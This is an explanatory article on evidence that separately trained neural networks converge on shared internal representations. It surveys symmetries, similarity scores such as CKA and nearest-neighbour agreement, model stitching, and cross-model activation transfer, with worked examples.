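# Evidence that different neural networks converge on shared representations

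## What a representation is and when two are the same

Representational convergence is the hypothesised tendency of separately trained neural networks to organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and better. Researchers have looked for it among networks that classify photographs, among language models, and between the two. The evidence is plentiful but hard to interpret, mostly because "the same representation" can mean several things, and two networks can pass one test of sameness but fail another.

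A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a series of steps called layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to it (the common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes on a single number, its activation. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. For one photograph, the activations of all the neurons in a layer form a list of numbers called an activation vector, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

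*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns a vector to each input. In practice nobody can inspect the whole function, so researchers run a fixed set of inputs through the network and stack the resulting vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. The inputs can be of any modality, or kind of data, such as images, text, audio or video.

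In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) gave modern form to the question of whether two networks arrive at the same representation. They trained four image classifiers of the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then paired each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same layer of another whose activations correlated best with its own. Some pairs were almost perfectly correlated, but 17% of the neurons in the first layer and 92% in the fourth had no partner with a correlation above 0.5.

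That could mean the networks had learned different things, or that matching neurons one to one is the wrong test. Li and colleagues tried a looser test, predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other network. About five neurons were enough for a decent prediction in the first layer, and between two and three in the second. They concluded that networks share small groups of dimensions without sharing the particular neurons that span them. The evidence for this comes from only two layers. In the deeper three, the predictions were poor even when every neuron was used, and the team did not know why. Much of the later work has been narrow too. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, an audit of dozens of vision models, criticizes the field for typically using a handful of models, one dataset and one measure.

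### Why comparing neuron with neuron fails

The numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990) and shows it algebraically. If P is the matrix that reorders the neurons, the layer's weights W become PW and its offsets b become Pb. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs, and multiplying the next layer's weights by the transpose of P undoes the reordering. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the paper counts about 10^55,109 such reorderings. The random seed determines which ordering a training run produces.

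Rotation makes it even harder to see that two representations are the same. Suppose a layer with two neurons responds to each of four photographs with a vector (x, y). The "rotated" column below shows each vector turned by about 53 degrees, which sends (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). The "stretched" column shows each vector with its second coordinate tripled.

| Photograph | Original | Rotated | Stretched |
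|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (10, 0) | (6, 8) | (10, 0) |
| Dog | (10, 5) | (2, 11) | (10, 15) |
| Car | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | (0, 15) |
| Truck | (−5, 5) | (−7, −1) | (−5, 15) |

Rotation changes all eight numbers but none of the distances. Cat and dog are 5 apart in both versions, and so are car and truck; dog and car are 10 apart, cat and car 11.2, dog and truck 15, and cat and truck 15.8. The next layer can also compute the same results from the rotated vectors if its weights are adjusted. For example, a neuron that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gets 10, 5, −5 and −10 on the original vectors, positive for animals and negative for vehicles. With weights of 1.4 and 0.2, it gets the same four results on the rotated vectors. However, rotation does not preserve the roles of individual neurons. The original first neuron gives both animals 10, while neither rotated neuron gives cat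 and dog the same value.

This also happens outside toy examples. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) retrained a film recommender on successive six-month windows of ratings. Rotating the whole embedding space does not change the training objective, so each version had a different orientation, and searching for similar films failed when it mixed vectors from two versions. Applying a single rotation, fitted after training, fixed the search.

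A network's freedom of this kind depends on its parts. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, successive blocks of layers read from and add to one running vector, the residual stream. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, show that rotating this stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match leaves the output unchanged, because the only nonlinear step along the stream rescales the vector by its length, and rotation preserves length. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same fact to compress language models. A transformer's feed-forward layers allow far less freedom. With the GELU function, their neurons can only be reordered, while ReLU allows slightly more, such as splitting one neuron into weighted copies. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*,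 speculate that this limited freedom may justify treating single neurons as meaningful units in ReLU networks. Comparing networks neuron by neuron is therefore hopeless in the residual stream but at least defensible in the feed-forward layers.

### Grades of sameness

Calling two representations "the same" therefore requires saying which differences are ignored. The table lists the commonly used grades of sameness. All but the last three compare one layer of each network on one set of inputs.

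| Grade | What has to match | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal up to reordering | Every neuron has an exact twin | Equal up to rotation; every single-neuron feature shared |
| Equal up to rotation or reflection | One rigid turn carries each vector onto its counterpart | Equal kernel; equal up to an invertible linear map |
| Equal kernel | The similarity of every pair of inputs | Equal up to rotation; equal neighbours |
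| Equal up to an invertible linear map | One reversible linear map carries each vector onto its counterpart | Whatever a linear layer can read from one, it can read from the other |
| Equal neighbours | Which inputs lie closest to each input | None of the grades above |
| Shared features | Some neurons or directions respond to the same property | Nothing about the remaining features |
| Shared algorithm | The same steps from input to output | Equal outputs |
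| Equal outputs | The final answers | Nothing about any layer inside |

A representation's kernel is the table of similarities between every pair of inputs, usually measured by the dot product (the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates). For cat and dog, the dot product is 100 before the rotation and 12 + 88 = 100 after it. The kernel also determines the distances, because the squared distance between two inputs is the sum of each one's dot product with itself, minus twice their dot product with each other. For cat and dog, that is 100 + 125 − 200 = 25. The rows and columns of a kernel stand for inputs, not neurons, so we can compare the kernels of networks with different widths. We can also compare the kernels of a vision network and a language network if each photograph comes with a caption.

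Rotation preserves the kernel, and the converse also holds. Maystre and colleagues prove that if two sets of D-dimensional vectors have nearly the same dot products, with a total discrepancy of ε (the root of the summed squared differences), then some rotation or reflection brings the sets to within (2D)^¼·√ε of each other. When ε is zero, the match is exact, so for networks of equal width, "equal kernel" and "equal up to rotation or reflection" are the same grade.

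Researchers disagree about whether a measure of similarity should ignore invertible linear maps. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer can undo any such map in its own weights. In the stretched column, cutting the weight on the second coordinate to a third of its value gives the same animal scores as before. But the stretch also changes the dog's nearest neighbour from the cat to the car, which is now 10 away while the cat is 15 away. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps ignores too much. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and their vectors are linearly independent, an invertible map can carry *any* representation onto any other, so every network gets the same score. They add that training is sensitive to stretching, and that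 networks started from different random weights tend to agree on which directions are large. They recommend ignoring only rotation and overall scale. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that even rotation should not be ignored when the axes carry meaning, as in word vectors built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright".

Having equal neighbours is a much weaker condition than having equal kernels. If the truck in the original column moves from (−5, 5) to (−9, 5), each photograph keeps the same nearest neighbour, even though the truck's distance from the car goes from 5 to 9. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) set out the intermediate steps in *From Plato to Aristotle*: equal distances imply that all pairs of inputs have the same order from closest to farthest, and equal order implies equal neighbours. Neither implication holds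 in reverse. For example, a distortion that stretches long distances more than short ones can leave the order unchanged. The paper gives this as one reason four recent studies of the same models reached conflicting conclusions.

Two trained networks can place the same inputs close together without placing them at similar distances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds convergence in which inputs lie close together but, after correcting for chance, little in the overall geometry. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the same tests showed models becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, without a matching similarity in how far apart those neighbours are.

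Networks with the same outputs can have very different internal representations. If we add a third neuron to the example that gives 100 for cat and truck and 0 for dog and car, and the next layer multiplies it by zero, the outputs stay the same but the cat's nearest neighbour becomes the truck. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that, for networks with one hidden layer, adding, duplicating and scaling neurons account for everything that the known function-preserving changes can do to the activations. They tested networks on XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, and found that kernels could be nearly uncorrelated between networks computing exactly the same function and highly correlated between networks computing different functions. *Not all solutions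 are created equal* (2026) establishes the same two kinds of mismatch between function and representation in two-layer linear networks.

These results show what can happen, but not what ordinary training produces. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which choosing the solution with the smallest weights removes this freedom. As Klabunde and colleagues note, we can still infer from two networks' clearly different outputs that their representations differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference.

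Features and algorithms are harder to place on this ladder. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as one neuron or one direction in the space of activations. Two networks can share a detector for curves and nothing else. Rotated copies share every direction but may share no neurons, so whether they "share features" depends on whether a feature means a neuron or a direction. An algorithm is the series of steps from input to output, and the activations of one layer do not determine it. Researchers are still working out when two algorithms count as the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a formal distance between the representations of two circuits that do the same task in different architectures, in order to relate that distance to whether the same explanation fits both.

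### Similarity, convergence and a common target

All of these grades describe how alike two networks are at one time. Convergence is a trend in which similarity rises as models become larger, better or more broadly trained. Suppose that in a family of ten image models, from tiny to enormous, any two agree on 60% of each photograph's nearest neighbours. These models are quite similar but show no convergence, because the large ones agree with each other no more than the small ones do. The similarity could arise simply because every model groups photographs by colour.

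Models can become more similar to one another each year without approaching a fixed representation, because the representation they share may change as much each year as it did the year before. Even if they do approach a fixed representation, it may reflect their training data rather than the world. For example, models trained on the same photographs could all learn to associate cows with grass because photographers often show them together.

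*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) contrasts two scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every well-performing network is different inside, and the parts of one are useless to another. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. Bansal and colleagues drew two predictions from the Anna Karenina scenario. The first, a claim about similarity, is that good networks should be able to exchange parts. The second, closer to a claim about a trend, is that better networks should have better versions of the same representation. Huh and colleagues added a claim about reality in their platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that the representation good networks share is a statistical model of the world behind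 the data.

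## Similarity scores and comparisons across architectures

Researchers usually measure how similar two networks are by running the same inputs through both and reducing the comparison to one number. Several such scores are in common use, and they can give completely different results for the same pair of networks because each leaves out different information.

### The main scores

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers, possibly of different widths, for the same n inputs. Before computing most of the scores, researchers subtract each neuron's mean activation from its column.

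Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has p pairs, where p is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. The score is the average of the p correlations, or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the score, so CCA has the weakness that Kornblith and colleagues pointed out for very wide layers.

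SVCCA (singular vector CCA) is an attempt to make CCA more robust. Before applying CCA, it discards each layer's weakest principal components. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered from the one along which the activations vary most to the one along which they vary least. A common choice is to keep enough components to cover 99% of the variance. Applying an invertible linear map to a layer's activations leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if the map does not alter which part of the space this step keeps.

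Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares the two kernels, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. It multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the kernels' sizes so that identical kernels score 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotation, reflection and overall scaling leave CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not. They also rewrite it in terms of principal components:

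CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the components of the two layers, each written as a list of n values (one per input) and scaled to length 1. The weights λᵢ and μⱼ are proportional to the variance that each component explains, so a component with ten times the variance counts ten times as much in CKA. The squared version of CCA is the same sum without the weights, divided by p.

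Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two networks by listing the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlating the two lists. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses the Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the distances rank. With straight-line distances, the score doesn't change under rotation, scaling or any distortion that keeps the distances in the same order.

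Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of vectors remain after the best possible rotation or reflection R:

d = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*,

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale both matrices to size 1, so that d runs from 0 (identical up to rotation and scale) to 2.

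The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score uses no distances beyond those needed to find neighbours. If N(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first network, and M(i) is the same for the second, the score is

(1/nk) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)|,

the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. It ignores anything that leaves the neighbour sets intact. One argument for such local measures, which *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) gives for a related score, is that long distances behave badly in spaces with many dimensions.

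### Five inputs in two networks

Suppose each layer has one neuron, so it represents every input as a point on a line. The two networks place five photographs as follows.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −7 | 11 | Dog |
| Dog | −5 | 9 | Cat |
| Car | −2 | −10 | Truck |
| Truck | −1 | −9 | Car |
| House | 15 | −1 | Truck |

All five nearest neighbours match, so the mutual 1-nearest-neighbour score is 1. But network A puts the animals next to the vehicles and the house far from both, while network B puts the house between the animals and the vehicles.

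The other scores reflect this. Both columns already average zero, so we can compute CKA from them directly. Their row-by-row products sum to −108, and their squares sum to 304 and 384, so CKA is 108² / (304 × 384), or 0.10. For RSA, we rank the ten distances in each network. The shortest two are the same in both, but the distance from dog to car is the third shortest in A and the eighth shortest in B. The correlation between the rankings is 0.20. The Procrustes distance is 1.37 out of a possible 2.

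The neighbour score depends on k. With k = 2 it falls to 0.6, barely above the 0.5 that random neighbours would give with so few inputs.

A single input can also change CKA a lot. If we move the house to 100 in both networks and change nothing else, CKA rises from 0.10 to 0.93, because that one distant input now accounts for most of the variance in both layers. The neighbour score instead falls to 0.8, because the house's nearest neighbour in network B is now the cat.

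Wu and Khosla built a larger artificial example, with 20 points in five classes, in which either local agreement or RSA can be high while the other is low. When they rearranged the classes but kept the layout inside each one, agreement among close neighbours was perfect but RSA over all pairs was 0.14. When they instead kept the classes in place and shuffled the points inside them, RSA was 0.93 but agreement among the closest neighbours was slightly negative.

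### Image classifiers

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check for any similarity score. If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the layer at the same position in the other. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA and 10.6% for plain CCA.

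Some of the earlier studies that found little similarity between networks used scores that fail this check, which explains much of the pessimism about whether networks learn similar representations. On transformers trained to translate, however, all the scores matched layers with some success.

The check ranks layers by similarity, and even the most similar layer may not be very similar. Kornblith and colleagues found that what the networks shared lay mainly in their largest principal components. In the layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Much of the similarity in that layer may just reflect the labels that both networks had learned to predict.

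They also found that networks became more similar as their layers widened, with CKA rising towards 1 soonest in the early layers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different later ones, and neither resembled an untrained network. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that raw CKA between unrelated representations also rises with width when there are few inputs, so the trend with width should be interpreted with some caution.

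In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many widths and depths. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. In networks that were large relative to their training data, a long run of consecutive layers had nearly identical representations. One principal component dominated the representations in all of these layers, and removing it made most of the pattern disappear.

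Wide and deep networks were reasonably similar at the same relative depth, except within this "block structure", where every network was different even when only the random seed had changed. Smaller networks showed the same pattern when trained on less data. So making a network bigger without adding training data can make a large part of it less similar to other networks.

It's unclear how much these differences matter. Nguyen and colleagues could delete some of the blocks involved with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that those layers contributed little. But wide and deep networks also made different mistakes. In a comparison of 100 networks of each kind, with nearly equal average accuracy on CIFAR-10, the two groups disagreed on individual photographs far more than chance would explain. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the gaps were real but tiny, with wide networks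 better at scenes (74.9% against 74.6% on one group of classes) and deep ones better at consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%).

Larger differences in architecture produce larger differences in representation. In a convolutional network, each early neuron responds to a small patch of the picture. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and can combine information from all of them starting in the first layer. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare vision transformers with ResNets, a type of convolutional network. Most of the models they used were trained on a private collection of about 300 million images. The lower half of the ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half matched about the next third. The transformer's final third did not closely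 resemble any part of the ResNet.

Raghu and colleagues could partly explain this. They sorted the first-layer components that move information between patches according to how far each one reaches. The short-range components produced representations much like those in the ResNet's early layers, and similarity fell steadily as the range grew. They suggest that the final third of the transformer's layers mostly work on a summary vector, which the transformer uses for its answer and the ResNet does not have.

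The amount of training data also mattered. When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger transformers did not learn short-range components in their early layers, and they performed much worse. With more data, they learned some of the locality that is built into a convolutional network. This fits the idea that better networks become more alike, although the finding comes from comparing how far the components reach, not from a similarity score.

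Similarity scores also depend on architecture in much smaller networks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that both SVCCA and CKA scores cluster by architecture among networks trained on three simple sequence tasks.

### Language models

Most large language models are transformers, so they differ less in design than networks with different architectures do. But companies train them separately, on different mixtures of text, and give them different numbers of layers.

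In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They fed in 2,048 web texts, recorded the activations at the end of each text, and computed the mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score for every layer of one model against every layer of another. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths scored higher than layers at different depths. A statistical test that allowed for dependence between nearby layers gave a p-value below 0.005 for each pair.

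One example is an advertisement for a series on ice climbing. Of the ten texts closest to it in layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, seven were also among the ten closest in layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.05 texts on average. The neighbours seemed unrelated to climbing, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

That seemingly trivial explanation may be right for those two layers. But layer 30 of the same Llama model had ten completely different neighbours, six of which also appeared at layer 40 of Gemma. Wolfram and Schein found no surface feature linking this second set. Even if one exists, it would still be surprising that two separately trained models switch from one cue to another at about the same relative depth.

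Similarity scores depend on the inputs. On web text, the base version of Gemma-2-9B and a version trained to follow instructions were similar at all depths, but their later layers differed much more on prompts designed to test instruction following. When one model was given English book passages and another was given the German translations, their representations were only weakly similar, mostly in the middle layers. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), how well similarities on one dataset carry over to another depends mainly on what the models were trained to do, and less on their architecture or size.

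Wu and Khosla measured how agreement between models varies with the distance between sentences. They compared the second-to-last layers of 16 language models on web text and found an RSA correlation of about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. They then kept only nearby pairs, where one sentence was among the closest neighbours of the other in at least one of the models. The correlation dropped to about 0.10 when each neighbourhood held 0.5% of the sentences, and was only 0.31 when it held 20%.

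This is compatible with Wolfram and Schein's result, because their score measures only which texts are neighbours, not how the distances among those neighbours compare. Part of the drop may be statistical, since correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range of values. Wu and Khosla's artificial examples show that the method doesn't inevitably produce the drop, but they don't rule out that the narrow range contributes to it.

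Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how models use their activations. For each of 1,456 words, they estimated the direction in a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. They then compared the layout of these directions across 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA corrected for small samples. Over 207 pairs of models from different families, the average score rose from 0.50 in the first block to 0.78 in the late layers. Shuffling the word labels reduced the score to 0.002. Comparing the activations themselves gave about the same score, 0.76.

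Only part of the 0.78 comes from what the layers have learned. Every language model uses a final table, with one vector per word, to turn its last activations into a choice of word. These tables alone scored 0.64 across families. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained blocks of ten models with random ones and kept the trained tables, the score was still 0.57, because a transformer's shortcuts pass the table's layout back through even untrained layers. The learned layers therefore added 0.21, which is substantial but much less than a reader would guess from the 0.78 alone.

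Within a family, the late-layer score rose by about 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Most of the increase occurred below about 1 billion parameters. By this measure, language models are quite similar, but among the larger ones, similarity increases slowly with size, if at all.

### Whether the scores track what networks do

Ding and colleagues argued that a similarity score should change when a representation loses important information, and should change little when nothing important is different. Their example of an unimportant difference was the random seed of BERT, an early language model with 12 layers.

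CKA did well on this test, but a weighted variant of CCA failed it. The CCA variant measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two differently seeded models than between the seventh layer and any other layer within the same model.

In the other test, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest. After each deletion they trained a simple classifier on what remained to see how well it could tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once the score differed by more than it does between two random seeds.

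| Score | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Classifier's accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected a difference only after the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This happened because CKA's formula gives weak components almost no weight, even though some of them clearly carried useful information. In broader tests with 30,480 examples, Procrustes distance performed most consistently. On one set of networks, no score predicted differences in accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance.

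The opposite failure also occurs. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes experiments that altered the representations in several layers to produce CKA values chosen in advance, while the network's behaviour stayed almost the same. In the example above, one house was enough to change the score. Anyone reporting a surprising CKA value should probably check whether a few extreme inputs are responsible.

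*From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested whether similarity scores track differences in models' predictions, and found that the best method depends on the architecture. Combining information from many layers helped for language transformers, while a suitably processed final layer was often enough for ResNet-style vision models.

A CKA close to 1 indicates that, on the inputs tested, the strongest directions of variation arrange those inputs in nearly the same way in both layers, up to rotation and scale. A high neighbour score indicates that each input has mostly the same nearest neighbours in both layers. Intermediate values are harder to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) rightly notes that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, and nobody can say in general whether 0.6 is high.

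Neither score explains why the models agree, and the reason can be uninteresting. The forum post *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* reports a CKA of 0.914 between the first layers of two Llama models of different sizes. The post's author was surprised, then realised that both models split text into the same units and probably represent those units with similar vectors before doing any real processing.

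Wu and Khosla tested what agreement between language models depends on by changing the sentences given to one model. Swapping subject and object, so that one model read "The president advised the doctor" and the other read "The doctor advised the president", hardly changed RSA. For these sentences, most of the agreement came from the words rather than from who did what to whom. Meaning still mattered, however. Adding or removing a negation cut RSA from 0.43 to 0.18, and scrambling the word order cut it from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.44. Yet RSA was still 0.31 when both models read lists of made-up words.

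A high score also doesn't mean that one layer could replace the other. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that a rotated copy of a layer's activations has a CKA of exactly 1 with the original, but the rest of the network usually performs badly when it receives the rotated version. The same paper found that some simple maps from one network's layer into another's preserved accuracy even though CKA between the mapped and original activations fell sharply.

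## Using one network's representations inside another

Two networks are interchangeable at a layer if the later part of one still works when it receives the other's activations, converted by a simple map. Similarity scores such as CKA compare only how two layers arrange the inputs, so they can be low when the layers are interchangeable and high when they are not. Bansal and colleagues give an example of each. Adding 1,000 neurons with random activations to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a map into another network can ignore those neurons. Shuffling the positions of the pixels leaves CKA unchanged but destroys the spatial structure that a convolutional network depends on.

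Interchangeability can also be one-way, with A's layer working inside B but B's layer failing inside A. The result is measured in a meaningful unit, such as percentage points of accuracy lost.

How strongly a success supports convergence depends on how flexible the map between the networks is. With no map, the test fails even between a network and a copy of it with the neurons reordered. At the other extreme, Bansal and colleagues retrained all of the receiving network's later layers and found that this could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. When all the later layers are retrained, they can learn the task from almost any representation.

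Useful maps have intermediate flexibility. A rotation works only where two layers already arrange the relevant inputs in much the same way. A general linear map can also stretch, so it can amplify a direction that the first network hardly uses and make it the main input to the second. A small neural network can change the representations even more, so its success is weaker evidence that the two networks represent the inputs similarly.

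### Stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi proposed the test in 2015 and called it stitching. By Bansal and colleagues' account, they found that certain early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, an early image classifier. Bansal and colleagues developed the method as follows:

1. Train two networks, A (the sender) and B (the receiver), and freeze their weights.
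2. Keep A's layers up to some layer ℓ, and B's layers after it.
3. Insert a small new layer, the stitch, between the two halves.
4. Train only the stitch, so that the combined network does B's task as well as possible.
5. Subtract B's original error from the combined network's error on new inputs. The difference is the stitching penalty.

The penalty is min L(B₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ A₍≤ℓ₎) − L(B), where L is the error and the minimum is over all permitted stitches s. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues permitted only a 1×1 convolution, which recombines the neurons at each position in the image but can't move information between positions.

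Networks that differed only in their random seed had penalties near zero at every layer, and never more than about 3 percentage points. This held for several convolutional designs and a vision transformer. Networks trained on ImageNet without labels also worked inside one trained with labels, with penalties of up to 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, yet the penalty never exceeded 3 points. So a network can use another's layer almost as well as its own even when the CKA between the two layers is mediocre.

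Bansal and colleagues also found some support for their prediction that better networks have better versions of the same representation. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 photographs improved a network trained on 10,000. Layers from wide networks improved narrow ones, but not the other way round.

A control experiment used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitch was not learning the task by itself.

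### Relative representations

Stitching requires a new training run for every pair of networks. Moschella and colleagues proposed a way around this, published in 2023. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, traces the underlying idea to a 2015 essay by Chris Olah and explains the method. The experimenter picks a set of inputs a₁, …, aₖ, called anchors, and replaces each activation vector E(z) with a list of its similarities to the anchors:

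r(z) = [sim(E(z), E(a₁)), …, sim(E(z), E(aₖ))].

The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the cat and the car are the anchors in the first section's example of four photographs, the truck's relative representation is (−0.71, 0.71) and the dog's is (0.89, 0.45) in both the original network and the rotated one.

A later layer trained on such lists can therefore accept them from another network without any stitch, provided the angles match in the two networks. The method still needs paired data, because both networks must process the same anchors. It also relies on the assumption being tested, since two networks that arrange their inputs differently will produce different lists.

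### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that they could stitch a late layer of one small ResNet into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. This should have failed if stitching worked by matching representations, because the early layer normally passes on far less processed representations. They suggested that the stitch instead found different activations that happened to produce the right answers.

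Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed between networks that rely on different features. They used pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. One network had learned to classify the pictures by colour alone, and another by shape alone. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network on its own, at every layer they tried.

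Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour network. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on grey digits, then trained and tested the stitch on the plain patches. The test contained no digits, yet accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits. In another experiment, without a sender, they drew ten random vectors, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and successfully stitched these copies into a digit classifier.

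This can happen because linear maps have the freedom described in the first section. With only ten clusters, the stitch just has to map one to a point that the receiver classifies as "0", another to a point that it classifies as "1", and so on.

The first experiment by Smith and colleagues follows normal stitching practice, and networks that rely on accidental cues such as background colour are common. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their last two tests depart from that practice, since Bansal and colleagues trained each stitch on the receiver's own task. A defender of stitching could object that this departure is large.

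Bansal and colleagues' untrained sender doesn't answer this objection. It detects stitches that are powerful enough to learn the task, whereas the random clusters were already sorted by class. Other controls do better:

- **Matching activations.** *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts stitches trained on the task with stitches fitted directly to the receiver's activations. Direct fitting is more demanding. A colour detector gives nearly the same vector for every 7, so no map from it can reproduce the difference between a slanted 7 and an upright one. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) notes that a successful stitch can ignore this kind of natural variation in the receiver.
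- **Checking what each network ignores.** *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* blames the failure on the method's blindness to changes in the input that leave a network's activations alone. Its modified test checks compatibility backwards as well as forwards. It could separate networks that used different cues, and it substantially reduced the problem that Smith and colleagues had found.
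- **Testing on new concepts.** A map fitted to ten clusters has no reason to put an eleventh in the right place. If it does, the two networks probably share more than a list of classes.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives an upper bound on the error after stitching from how well the two kernels align. But a low error doesn't imply that the kernels align, so success with a trained stitch is weak evidence of alignment by itself.

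### Plato's Key

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, is the most direct test on language models so far. It tests whether one model can use another's internal representation of, say, a country. The map between models is much stricter, and it is tested on new subjects.

Suppose a recipient model is given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it normally completes with "Berlin". Cheng and colleagues take the activation vector of a different model, the donor, at the word "France". They convert this vector and use it to replace the recipient's own vector at "Germany" in a single layer. The recipient then outputs "Paris".

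The proposed explanation is that the early and middle layers of a language model build a "key" at the last word of the subject, and later layers use it to look up the answer in the model's weights. The donor therefore supplies the key, and the recipient uses it to retrieve "Paris" from its own weights.

The conversion is

ẑ = μ_B + s·R(z − μ_A),

where z is the donor's vector, μ_A and μ_B are the average keys in the donor and the recipient, R is a rotation or reflection, and s is a single number that adjusts for the recipient's larger or smaller spread. To find R, put the centred keys for the training facts into two matrices, Z_A and Z_B, with one column per key. The singular value decomposition then splits Z_B·Z_Aᵀ into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, written UΣVᵀ. Dropping the stretch leaves R = UVᵀ, the same best-fitting rotation that Procrustes distance uses. None of this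 involves training by trial and error.

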